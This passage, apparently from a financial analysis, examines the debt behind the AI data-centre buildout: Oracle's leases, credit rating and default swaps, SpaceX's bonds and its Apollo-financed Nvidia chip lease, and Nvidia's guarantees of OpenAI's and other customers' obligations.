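In every case Oracle also owes $15 billion of rent for the ten years after that, and will need new chips to use the building. If Hazel had supplied its own chips, Oracle would have no $25 billion loan to repay, but it would still owe the rent.

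Oracle's management says the better outcome is what currently happens. It told analysts in September that customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips, and that it had renewed or resold capacity at prices 20% above previous contracts, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. This is good evidence that Oracle can replace a single customer who leaves while demand is strong, but much weaker evidence that it could replace OpenAI, whose failure would leave several cloud companies looking for new customers at once. Investors would probably also be less willing to fund the AI developers most likely to replace OpenAI.

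### Ratings and default swaps

On 9 July, S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the last step above junk. It kept the outlook "stable", which suggests that it did not expect to change the rating again soon. Oracle's shares rose 2.7% that day, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). Stanciuc's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026) pointed out that bond investors were already pricing the debt closer to junk, which may explain why the shares rose.

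According to 财新网's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026), S&P cut Oracle's long-term issuer credit rating to BBB- because of growing capital expenditure, an uncertain path to profit, a fast-changing industry and dependence on a few customers. Quirke adds that S&P admitted underestimating how much Oracle would need to invest. S&P now expected free cash flow of about −$42 billion in fiscal 2027, a deficit nearly twice as large as it had forecast.

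Some critics think S&P was too lenient. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, accepts that agencies may give companies time to prove a business model but argues that the figures still have to make sense. Dubitsky thinks the rating should be six steps lower. He puts Oracle's leverage at 9.3, more than double the ratio on its reported debt, so he presumably counts many of its future commitments as debt. As with ZeroHedge's $1.8 trillion, his figure is a fair warning about how much Oracle has promised to pay but overstates what it has borrowed.

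The price of a credit default swap, a contract that insures a lender against a borrower's default, is a more frequent measure of investors' opinion. Five-year swaps on Oracle were already at a two-year high in November 2025, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). A month later they were at their highest since 2009, according to Reportify's *Oracle’s Credit Risk Hits Highest Since 2009 on Earnings*. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) linked a new record in July to cheap Chinese AI models, which might make renting out computing less profitable. The steepest rise came in the autumn and ended with another record on 4 December, reported in BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

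| Date | Price (basis points) | Yearly cost of insuring $10m | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 | $80,000 | Axios |
| 11 December 2025 | 141 | $141,000 | Reportify |
| March 2026 | 199 | $199,000 | GMT8 Press |
| July 2026 | 212 | $212,000 | Axios |
| 12 November 2026 | About 300 | $300,000 | Dubitsky |
| 1 December 2026 | 371 | $371,000 | 中财网 |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | $385,000 | BriefTea |

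A rough formula turns these prices into a chance of default:

yearly chance of default = swap price ÷ (1 − share that lenders recover)

If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, the latest price implies a chance of default of about 6.4% a year, or 28% over five years. In November 2025 the implied five-year chance was under 7%.

The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge for taking the risk, and many buyers want it for reasons unrelated to Oracle's finances. In late 2025, banks that had made construction loans linked to Oracle were buying swaps to protect themselves, and trading over ten weeks rose to $9.2 billion from $410 million a year earlier, Treasury & Risk (2025) reported. In March, the credit manager John Lloyd told Bloomberg that the swaps had become a gauge of how much the AI industry was borrowing, and that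 their rise was not a bet against Oracle's business, GMT8 Press reported.

Lloyd's explanation is less convincing now than it was in March, because the latest jump followed the news about OpenAI's revenue, which matters more to Oracle than to almost anyone else. Oracle's shares fell more than 9% on 4 December to below $100, and had halved since the start of the year, according to 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026). The yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47%, compared with 4.54% on the bonds due in the same year that Nvidia sold in June.

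That yield matters for the $20 billion Oracle still plans to raise, not for its existing bonds. If Oracle borrowed all of it at 8.47%, it would pay $1.7 billion a year in interest, on top of a bill that was running at about $5.8 billion a year in the spring. Oracle could afford that, but a downgrade to junk would be more troublesome because fewer investors would buy its new bonds and some holders might have to sell.

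### What the software business can carry

Besides its contracts, Oracle's defenders can point to two sources of revenue that don't depend on OpenAI. Software support, the yearly fees that companies pay to keep their Oracle databases maintained, brought in $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026. These fees have hardly changed in two years. Business applications brought in another $15.9 billion and are growing by about 10% a year.

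Fiscal 2025 is a reasonable guide to what Oracle could earn if its AI business failed, since most of its AI capacity opened later. Operating cash flow that year was $20.8 billion after about $3.6 billion of interest, or $24.4 billion before interest. The older businesses could therefore cover almost twice the $13.4 billion that Oracle's current debts require over a year, which consists of about $5.8 billion of interest and $7.6 billion of principal.

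The leases change the result. If they last 15 years on average, the $288 billion comes to about $19 billion a year once all of them have begun. Suppose that half of the buildings are for OpenAI and stand empty, while the other half pay for themselves:

13.4 + 9.6 = $23.0 billion

That is just within the $24.4 billion, with almost nothing left for dividends or new equipment. If all the buildings stood empty, the total would be $32.6 billion, which Oracle could not pay. The software business can therefore support Oracle's existing debt, but it cannot also cover the cost of much more than half of the data centres if they stand empty. This estimate is rough and depends heavily on the assumption that Oracle finds no other tenants and gets no relief from its landlords.

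Some lenders are exposed to the same risk without owning any Oracle bonds. Dubitsky reports that an $18 billion loan for a data centre that a developer is building for Oracle in New Mexico had fallen to about 90 cents on the dollar. Oracle's promise to limit its own bond sales in 2026 did not cover such loans.

### Where Oracle falls among Minsky's borrowers

Oracle is a hedge borrower before capital expenditure is counted. In fiscal 2026 it had $36.6 billion of operating cash before interest, about three times what it needed to pay $4.6 billion of interest and repay $6.9 billion of bonds and loans.

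Oracle looks weaker once capital expenditure is counted. By Schroeder's method, which adds investment to debt service, it needed $67.2 billion and was $30.6 billion short, which makes it a speculative borrower, like Alder. The harsher method deducts investment first, which leaves −$19.1 billion and nothing for interest, and would make Oracle a Ponzi borrower.

The harsher method is more justified for Oracle than for Amazon or Alphabet, because Oracle has promised customers the capacity it is building and can't simply cancel next year's data centres. But Oracle was borrowing to buy equipment for customers who had signed contracts, not to pay old interest. It has since raised $20 billion from shareholders, which it doesn't have to repay.

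Speculative is therefore the fairest label, and Oracle's cash position for the rest of fiscal 2027 supports it. If S&P's forecast is right, between September and May Oracle will spend about $37 billion more than it takes in. Dividends at the current rate add almost $5 billion, and $7.6 billion of debt falls due by the following August. Oracle would need about $49 billion to cover all this, and it had $36.4 billion of cash. It would have to raise at least $12 billion from investors in the first half of 2027, or less if it received more prepayments. According to 中财网, management does not expect free cash flow to turn positive until the second half of fiscal 2028.

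## SpaceX's borrowing and its purchases of Nvidia chips

Like Oracle, Elon Musk's SpaceX has an established business behind a much riskier AI one. It launches rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. In February 2026 it bought xAI, Musk's AI developer, which makes the Grok chatbot. Oracle was profitable while it borrowed, but SpaceX was losing money.

SpaceX listed its shares in June and sold $25 billion of ordinary bonds a few days later. In October the press reported that it was in talks to borrow another $40 billion for Nvidia chips. Those talks ended in a lease, which differs from the June bonds in almost every respect:

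| | June bonds | Chip lease signed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $25bn | Up to $51.3bn of equipment, with about $43.6bn financed |
| Who borrows | SpaceX | A separate trust, which SpaceX pays rent |
| Average interest rate | About 5.9% | About 8.3% |
| Length | 11.7 years on average | About five years for each batch of chips |
| Security | None | The chips |
| Purpose | Largely refinancing | Nvidia chips |

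### The June bonds

SpaceX was not short of cash when it sold the bonds, because it had just raised $86 billion from its share listing (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*). But it had a $20 billion bridge loan due in September 2027. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. Before the sale, *SpaceX preparing AI bond offering*, a TheStreet article reprinted by Mahoning Matters, reported that the proceeds would refinance that loan. Sparks expected the same.

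The debt totals suggest that SpaceX did use the money this way. *SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle All Want Billions in AI Chip Debt* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that SpaceX's debt rose from $30.6 billion to $39.7 billion over the quarter. The bonds alone would have raised it to $55.6 billion, so SpaceX must have repaid about $16 billion of older debt, or more if it also borrowed elsewhere. Minsky's speculative borrower also replaces one debt with another, but SpaceX could have repaid the loan outright with its shareholders' money.

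SpaceX may have borrowed to build a track record in debt markets. Matt Woodruff of the research firm CreditSights said it would probably want one soon because it would need more money later for capital expenditure. People close to Nvidia's bond sale gave a similar motive, saying Nvidia wanted to establish a benchmark.

The bonds carry an average coupon of about 5.86%, according to *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (Faisal, 2026). Interest on $25 billion at that rate is nearly $1.5 billion a year, about $260 million more than Nvidia pays on the same amount. That is a small premium for lending to a loss-making company, and investors soon demanded more. By mid-July the bonds' prices had fallen so far that their yields were comparable to those on junk bonds, Ma reported. SpaceX still owed bondholders the same payments, but original buyers who sold at the lower prices took a loss.

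### Losses, revenue and spending

SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Its AI unit lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, so the rest of the company seems to have made money, though a unit's loss and a company's net loss usually leave out different costs. Losses grew quickly in the first quarter of 2026, when SpaceX lost $4.28 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion, or about 91 cents for each dollar of sales.

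SpaceX's revenue has since risen much faster than analysts expected in June. It reached $14.58 billion in the quarter to 30 September, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). The AI business, which SpaceX now calls its Super Intelligence segment, brought in $7.56 billion of that, up from $813 million a year earlier. The segment sells computing power, Grok and the coding tool Cursor.

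Spending has risen too. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, expected capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026). That is about two and a half times the previous quarter's revenue, and spending at that rate would use up the $86 billion from the listing in a little over two quarters. In June analysts had expected about $276 billion of capital expenditure over four years, with free cash flow turning positive in 2030. At the fourth-quarter pace, SpaceX would spend that amount in under two years. Sparks's description of SpaceX as a cash-burner still fits, though its sales have tripled since he wrote.

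### Why a loss-making company got an investment-grade rating

All three large agencies gave SpaceX investment-grade ratings in June. Moody's rated it Baa1 and Fitch BBB+, equivalent grades three steps above junk, while S&P rated it BBB, one step lower. SpaceX's shares were falling from a record high at the time (Euronews, *SpaceX lands investment-grade ratings as shares tumble*, 2026).

A credit rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will pay its lenders, so a company doesn't need to make a profit to get one. Depreciation lowers profit without using cash, so a company can report a loss and still collect enough cash to pay interest. It can also pay from savings, and SpaceX's new money from shareholders was more than twice its debt.

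According to 东方财富网's *标普授予SpaceX“BBB”信用评级* (2026), S&P based its rating mainly on the strong performance of SpaceX's launch and satellite internet businesses, offset by the company's enormous need for capital and the uncertainty of its AI business. S&P expected SpaceX's adjusted leverage to peak at 1.2 in 2028 and stay below 2.0 through 2029. It allows Oracle leverage of about 4.5 at a rating just one step lower, so it evidently considered SpaceX's business much less predictable.

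The forecast looks optimistic beside JPMorgan's estimate, which Ma cites, that SpaceX would raise $375 billion from debt between 2026 and 2030. If all of that were outstanding in 2030, leverage of 2.0 would require:

375 ÷ 2.0 = $188 billion of EBITDA

Analysts expected only $177 billion of revenue that year. The comparison overstates the EBITDA SpaceX would need, because some of the new debt would replace old debt and S&P normally deducts cash when it calculates adjusted debt. But even if half of the $375 billion refinanced old debt, SpaceX would need EBITDA of $94 billion, more than half of its expected revenue.

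The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026) reported a similar complaint at the time from some investors, who were sceptical of a high-grade borrower that was burning cash and relying on future growth. It also quoted one expert who called the business both unusually strong and unusually hard to model. The agencies' case is reasonable for the debt SpaceX had in June, but for the debt it has taken on since, their case depends much more on AI income.

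### Customers who can leave in 90 days

Much of that income comes from renting computing power to two of SpaceX's AI competitors. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

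At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter. That would be about half of the AI segment's revenue in the September quarter and about a fourth of SpaceX's total revenue. Google's full payments began after that quarter and should add another $2.8 billion a quarter.

The totals of $45 billion and $30 billion are not firm commitments. Either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. TheStreet wrote that SpaceX's prospectus did not make this clear, but Willison (2026) quotes a sentence from the prospectus that states it plainly. Particle News reports that Google could leave or pay less if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September or within a one-month grace period, and that after 31 December either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice.

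Suppose both customers gave notice on 1 January 2027:

| | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments due from January 2027 to the end of the contract | $36.3bn | $27.6bn | $63.9bn |
| Payments due during the notice period | $3.8bn | $2.8bn | $6.5bn |

A lender can therefore count on only about a tenth of the remaining money. The rest depends on both customers still wanting the chips at the agreed price. They are most likely to leave when computing has become cheaper elsewhere, and SpaceX would then have to rent out the same chips for less. In effect the contracts protect SpaceX from a fall in prices for three months. (SpaceX can also leave, which would help it if prices rose.)

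Google described the deal as a short-term bridge to meet unexpected demand, Particle News reported. It pays the equivalent of roughly $8,400 a month for each of about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11.50 an hour, including the supporting hardware. Google also designs its own AI chips and would have little reason to keep paying that much once it had enough of them.

Neither company necessarily plans to cancel. Anthropic had promised to buy far more computing than it could pay for from current revenue, so it was unlikely to want less. But a lender to SpaceX cannot count on these agreements as it would on a long lease with a financially strong tenant, and the lenders in the October deal did not rely on them.

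### From reported loan to signed lease

The *Financial Times* reported on 6 October that SpaceX was in early talks to borrow about $40 billion. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the plan as $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt. Apollo was leading the talks, PIMCO was considering a share, and the parties expected to finish in 2027.

SpaceX signed a binding commitment letter on 24 October with an entity that Apollo manages, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). SpaceX would now lease the chips instead of borrowing to buy them. Musk announced on X the next day that the company had "closed" the financing, but SpaceX was still aiming to complete the deal by the end of the year, as Reuters reported, and had not yet fixed the interest rate.

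Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of senior and subordinated notes in November to fund the deal, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026), and said strong demand had let them enlarge the sale. SpaceX signed the master lease on 1 December. So the deal has closed, but SpaceX owes no regular rent until chips arrive, which it expects in the first half of 2027.

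Faisal describes the final deal as a quarter larger than the one SpaceX announced in October. That compares the full price of the equipment in the final deal with only the financed amount in the October one. The financed amount rose from about $40 billion to $43.6 billion, or 9%. Most of the remaining difference comes from a new requirement that SpaceX pay 15% of the price of each batch in advance, up to $7.7 billion in all.

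The demand should also be discounted somewhat, because one of the anchor investors was Goldman Sachs Asset Management, whose parent company was helping to sell the notes, and because the yields were very generous. 财联社's *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价* (2026) reported that the largest part, about $25.2 billion, yielded 8.259% when the average US investment-grade bond yielded about 5.95%. Notes due in 2031 paid a spread of 290 basis points, compared with 35 for Nvidia's June bonds of the same maturity.

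Davis Hebert of CreditSights said that some investors were doubtful about the new deal because they had lost money when SpaceX's June bonds fell, so the sellers offered a higher spread to attract them. Government bond yields had also risen since June, but the five-year yield was up only about 0.6 percentage points, a small part of the gap between the lease's 8.28% and the June bonds' 5.86%.

### How a chip-backed loan works

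The lease has the same basic structure as other chip-backed loans:

1. Saturn Funding Trust, a special-purpose vehicle that an Apollo affiliate manages, raises money from investors.
2. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost of a batch of chips. The trust supplies the other 85%, buys the chips and owns them.
3. SpaceX installs the chips in data centres it has chosen. Each quarter it pays the trust one nineteenth of the financed cost, plus interest on the balance.
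4. The trust uses the rent to repay its investors.
5. After 19 quarters the debt is gone, and SpaceX can buy the chips for a nominal sum.

Second Order by TKN describes this arrangement as ownership paid for in instalments. If every batch were in use, SpaceX would owe about $3.2 billion in rent in the first quarter, and Faisal estimates $12.5 billion for the first full year. Electricity, buildings and staff cost extra. The first quarter's rent would equal 42% of the AI segment's latest quarterly revenue, or 84% if Anthropic's payments stopped.

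The lease contains a "hell-or-high-water" clause, which requires SpaceX to pay the rent whatever happens, even if the chips sit idle, become outdated or lack electricity. If SpaceX leaves early, it must pay the whole remaining balance plus a penalty. SpaceX is therefore committed to paying the investors for five years, although its own customers have not made it a similar commitment.

If SpaceX stopped paying, the trust could take back the chips and sell or rent them to somebody else, but it could not seize rockets or satellites. US courts usually treat a lease that ends in a nominal purchase as a secured loan, so the trust would probably have first claim on the chips' value and join SpaceX's unsecured creditors for anything still owed. Taking the chips back would be awkward because they earn nothing without a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity. The rating agency KBRA (2026)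 lists the difficulty of replacing the operator among the risks of such loans, along with resale value and the chance of finding a new tenant.

财联社 wrote that the structure aims to keep the trust's borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet and protect its credit rating. It may only partly succeed, because the lease itself should become a SpaceX liability once it begins. SpaceX has not yet disclosed how it will account for the lease. If it records all $43.6 billion, that liability will exceed its total reported debt in June.

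SpaceX had financed chips this way before, with more protection for the lenders. In February 2026 a vehicle managed by Valor Equity Partners, a long-standing investor in Musk's companies, bought $5.4 billion of chips and leased them to SpaceX for five years. The vehicle borrowed $3.5 billion at 7.375% and raised $1.9 billion of equity, according to Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*. The chips could lose 35% of their value before they were worth less than the original loan, compared with 15% in the new deal.

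Other recent deals suggest that lenders care more about who will pay than about the chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* that CoreWeave borrowed at about 7% for equipment that a contract with Meta would pay for, while debt backed by SpaceX's own credit carried a rate of 8.28%. In another loan, which CoreWeave itself guaranteed, the lenders financed just 70% of the chips' cost.

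### When the chips are worth less than the loan

How much protection the chips provide depends on how fast they lose value. Take a $10 billion batch on the terms SpaceX signed. SpaceX pays $1.5 billion in advance, and the trust finances $8.5 billion:

balance after *n* quarters = 8.5 × (1 − *n* ÷ 19)

The table compares that balance with the chips' resale value if they lose a quarter of their remaining value each year, and if they lose half:

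| End of year | Loan balance | Chips' value, slow depreciation | Chips' value, fast depreciation | Shortfall, fast depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.7bn | $7.5bn | $5.0bn | $1.7bn |
| 2 | $4.9bn | $5.6bn | $2.5bn | $2.4bn |
| 3 | $3.1bn | $4.2bn | $1.3bn | $1.9bn |
| 4 | $1.3bn | $3.2bn | $0.6bn | $0.7bn |
| 5 | $0 | $2.4bn | $0.3bn | None |

The lenders could recover everything by selling the chips at the end of any year if the chips depreciate slowly. With fast depreciation, they would fall short for most of the loan, and the shortfall would be largest after two years. Lenders risk a shortfall if the chips lose more than about 30% of their remaining value a year.

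A shortfall costs the lenders nothing as long as SpaceX keeps paying. If it defaulted after two years of fast depreciation, the trust would get $2.5 billion for the chips and have an unsecured claim for the other $2.4 billion. If SpaceX's unsecured creditors recovered 40%, the same assumption as for Oracle, the trust would collect about $3.5 billion in total, or 70% of what it was owed. Because of the chips, its investors would still recover much more than holders of the June bonds, who would get 40%.

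Recent prices give some support to each column. If resale values had fallen as fast as the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 did from its 2024 peak, they would have dropped by more than 60% a year, a steeper decline than in the fast case. But there was an acute shortage in 2024, and Oracle has since resold capacity at higher prices. Lenders have little experience selling large numbers of used AI chips, and KBRA considers the chips' value in a forced sale uncertain, Faisal reported.

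The slow column is a poor guide to what lenders would recover after a default. Even if chips hold their value well in ordinary years, SpaceX is most likely to default when demand for computing has collapsed.

### The October readings

Ehsan, writing for 24/7 Wall St. on 8 October, warned that SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle were seeking long-term debt for chips that would be obsolete before the loans matured. He pointed out that SpaceX's existing bonds had an average of 11.7 years left until maturity, while AI chips lose value within a few years. He also expected SpaceX to borrow the $40 billion in its own name.

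The signed lease addresses much of this. SpaceX will repay each batch in just under five years, about as long as the hyperscalers expect their servers to last, so it won't still be paying for the chips in the late 2030s. The balance falls every quarter, though the chips may still lose value faster than the debt shrinks, as in the fast case above.

His warning is more convincing about the June bonds, though they largely replaced an earlier loan and aren't secured by particular chips. Many of those bonds will still be outstanding when the Vera Rubin chips that SpaceX is leasing wear out or become outdated. SpaceX will then have to finance another generation of chips to keep earning AI income. Its rocket and satellite businesses make this easier to manage, since they brought in about $7 billion of revenue in the September quarter.

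The Motley Fool saw the same talks as good news for Nvidia, and both readings can be right. The trust pays the chip and server makers when it buys each batch, but its investors wait almost five years to receive all their money, so Nvidia can profit from the sale even if the lease later goes wrong. Nvidia also has little competition for SpaceX's orders. Musk told investors in August that SpaceX was "exclusive to NVIDIA".

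The benefit to Nvidia is less certain after this sale. Some of the $51.3 billion will go to server makers. Nvidia also owns shares in SpaceX, so it would share in the company's losses as well as benefit from its spending. To place more orders of this size, SpaceX would need to find customers for the new chips and lenders willing to finance the next ones.

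## Nvidia's guarantees of its customers' debt

SpaceX could lease its Nvidia chips on its own investment-grade rating. OpenAI is a bigger customer for computing but spends cash too fast to earn such a rating easily, so its landlords and lenders want a guarantor with stronger credit. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations at a data centre site in Ohio, more than four times what Nvidia had borrowed in June.

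Duprey and Sparks had both judged in June that Nvidia's balance sheet was not the problem, which was true of the debts it had then. Signing a guarantee does not immediately add to a company's debt, but the company may have to pay if its customer fails. OpenAI would be most likely to fail in a slump that was also hurting Nvidia's sales.

### The July deals reported at $750 billion

*Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia was working on deals potentially worth more than $750 billion. The largest, which Nvidia valued at more than $500 billion, was an initiative with SK Group, the parent of the South Korean memory chip maker SK Hynix. Nvidia was also discussing a backstop (a promise to pay if another party fails to) of up to $250 billion to help OpenAI rent computing power from a US data centre project, according to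 财联社's *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026). Those two figures add up to $750 billion, but 财联社 also mentioned talks about financing a $350 billion project to buy Nvidia chips for OpenAI, so the total under discussion may have been higher.

The total is not very meaningful, because it adds the value of a joint business plan to the most that Nvidia could lose on a guarantee. The SK figure also can't have been money that Nvidia was bound to pay, because two days after the announcement Nvidia's commitments totaled $422 billion, of which $366 billion were its own and $56 billion were in support of customers. Its orders for parts and manufacturing capacity had grown from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months, and memory made up much of that. Some of those orders may well have been with SK Hynix.

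### What Nvidia signed in Ohio

A smaller version of the OpenAI backstop became binding in August. OpenAI will rent a campus that the energy developer SB Energy is building in Pike County, Ohio, with room for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia guaranteed part of what OpenAI will owe for "land, power, and shell", meaning the site, the electricity and the buildings without the chips. The signed agreement also covers the cost of transmission lines, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*.

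SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases and expects to finish the first in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the corresponding lease begins, then shrinks over the lease's 20 years. Nvidia has to pay only after certain defaults by OpenAI, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

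Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the same site. At the same rate per gigawatt, that would add:

105 ÷ 4.25 × 3.8 = $94 billion

The total would then be about $199 billion, not very far from the $250 billion in the July reports.

The harm to Nvidia from a default would depend on how quickly it had to pay. If the $105 billion fell due evenly over 20 years, Nvidia would pay $5.25 billion a year, or about 3% of its tax-adjusted free cash flow of $162 billion. If it all fell due at once, it would equal nearly eight months of that cash flow, or almost twice the cash and marketable debt securities Nvidia held in July. Nvidia could still pay if its business remained healthy.

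The harsher test from earlier cut free cash flow by 90%, to about $16 billion a year. Interest on Nvidia's bonds then took only 9% of it. Adding the guarantee payments gives:

(1.45 + 5.25) ÷ 16.2 = 41%

Nvidia would still be solvent, though with much less room, and if it had to pay the whole $105 billion in such a year, it would have to borrow heavily or sell assets. The conclusion about the June bonds therefore still stands, but it now depends on Nvidia's profits holding up even when OpenAI could not pay its rent, an assumption that the earlier test of those bonds did not require.

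### Binding promises and plans

By late October the most that Nvidia could owe on all its guarantees had risen to $118 billion, up $9.5 billion in a quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had also supported customers in ways that it does not count as guarantees:

| Arrangement | Largest amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
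| OpenAI's Ohio leases | $105bn | Signed, takes effect in phases from fiscal 2029 |
| Other guarantees | $13bn | Signed |
| Agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36bn (July) | Signed, shrinks as other customers use the capacity |
| Data centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20bn (July) | Signed, begins in fiscal 2028 and 2029 |
| Promised purchases of shares | $25bn (July) | Committed, with conditions |
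| Support for the $500bn financing plan | $125bn | Optional, final agreements pending in August |
| Financing for OpenAI's chip purchases | $350bn | Reported talks |

Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio guarantee is very unlikely to have cost it anything by December either, since no building there was due to be finished before 2028.

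The AI cloud agreements can cost Nvidia money even if no one defaults. Nvidia agrees to rent some of the capacity of a neocloud that buys its equipment. The neocloud can take the capacity back if it finds a customer willing to pay more. Otherwise Nvidia keeps paying. In effect, Nvidia insures the neocloud against empty data centres, and in some cases it gets a share of the revenue when they are full. Nvidia's guarantees for neoclouds' leases are smaller, at $3.5 billion in July, and the neoclouds had put $712 million in escrow to cover part of any loss.

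Nvidia's guarantees, rental agreements and leases together backed about $174 billion of its customers' costs. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gave a larger figure of $540 billion in November, but that includes commitments to suppliers, which Nvidia should mostly recover through chip sales.

Treating all $118 billion of guarantees as Nvidia's own borrowing would bring its debt, including bonds, to about $152 billion, or 1.1 times its operating income in the last full financial year. For the bonds alone, the ratio was below 0.25 after the June sale. Even with the guarantees counted in full, Nvidia would owe less relative to earnings than most large companies, and its earnings have grown a great deal since that year.

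### The $500 billion financing plan

Nvidia announced a broader scheme in August. It signed memorandums of understanding with the financial firms Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The firms would set up platforms to raise more than $500 billion from investors such as insurers and pension funds to finance data centres for Nvidia's customers.

SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to fail?* (2026) stressed that the plan was not a fund holding $500 billion. The firms had not yet completed final agreements, and nobody had committed the money to particular projects. Nvidia's results statement later that month still described the plan as subject to definitive agreements.

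Under the plan, a separate vehicle would buy or lease the chips for each project, much as in SpaceX's deal. But SpaceX promised to pay nearly the full cost of its chips. If the first customer's contract is shorter, lenders also need to know what the chips will be worth when it ends.

Nvidia offered to help with that risk. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* reported that the company might support the chips' residual value for "up to 25% of an opportunity". It would decide case by case, so it could decline projects it considers weak. A quarter of $500 billion is $125 billion, the figure in most accounts of the backstop. Nvidia would owe that much only if the firms raised the full $500 billion, Nvidia gave every project the maximum support, and all the chips then lost enough value.

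Some evidence suggests that old chips keep their value. CoreWeave recently rented out A100 chips, which date from 2020, at what it called an attractive price in a contract that runs until 2029. It also said a typical five-year contract brings in enough to repay the debt on the equipment. But it agreed to those terms during a shortage. SiliconANGLE observed that if lenders trusted the resale values, they would not need Nvidia's support.

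### Who loses the first dollar

Nvidia's wording leaves unclear how it would share losses with lenders. If it backs "25%" of a customer's $100 debt, it could be covering the first $25 of losses or a quarter of every loss. On a $20 loss, Nvidia would pay $20 in the first case and $5 in the second.

| Loss on the $100 | First $25: Nvidia pays | First $25: lenders lose | Quarter share: Nvidia pays | Quarter share: lenders lose |
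|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $0 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| $25 | $25 | $0 | $6.25 | $18.75 |
| $40 | $25 | $15 | $10 | $30 |
| $60 | $25 | $35 | $15 | $45 |
| $100 | $25 | $75 | $25 | $75 |

Both guarantees are capped at $25, so both would appear as the same number in a headline, but they would cost Nvidia the same amount only if the lenders recovered nothing. Suppose there is an 80% chance of no loss, a 15% chance of losing $20 and a 5% chance of losing $60. The average loss is $6. With the first-loss guarantee, Nvidia would bear $4.25 of that and lenders $1.75. With the quarter share, Nvidia would bear $1.50 and lenders $4.50.

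The first-loss version would therefore reduce borrowing costs more, which helps Nvidia sell chips. It would also give lenders less reason to check borrowers carefully, because they could ignore any loss below $25. With a quarter share, they would bear part of any loss. If the final agreements use the first-loss version, $125 billion of support would be much riskier for Nvidia than the same amount under a quarter share, and the loans it supports would probably be worse.

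Residual-value support could also be narrower than either, paying only if the chips are worth less than an agreed amount when a contract ends. A lender whose customer stopped paying in year two might then get no help from Nvidia.

### How the money goes round

These deals are examples of the circular financing that PIMCO had warned about. Take Aspen, an invented neocloud that wants to build a $10 billion data centre containing $6 billion of Nvidia chips, and has to borrow the full amount:

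1. Nvidia promises Aspen's lenders that it will cover up to $2.5 billion of their losses.
2. The lenders, now safer, charge Aspen 8% instead of 10%. This saves Aspen $200 million a year and may decide whether it builds at all.
3. Aspen borrows the $10 billion and buys the chips.
4. Nvidia books $6 billion of revenue when it delivers them. Its gross margin is about 75%, so it earns $4.5 billion before other expenses and tax.
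5. Aspen rents out the chips. If enough customers pay, it repays the lenders and Nvidia's guarantee costs nothing. If too few do, Aspen defaults and Nvidia pays.

Nvidia can also invest in the customer directly, in which case it pays out cash at the first step and gets some of it back at the third. Tunguz recounted that when Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said most of the money would go back to Nvidia.

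If Aspen failed and Nvidia paid the full $2.5 billion, Nvidia would still keep $2 billion of its gross profit from the sale, while the lenders could lose several times what Nvidia paid. Nvidia can therefore afford to support projects that a careful lender would reject, especially if Aspen would not have bought the chips otherwise. Something other than the cost of the guarantee has to restrain Nvidia, such as the damage that a failed customer would do to later sales.

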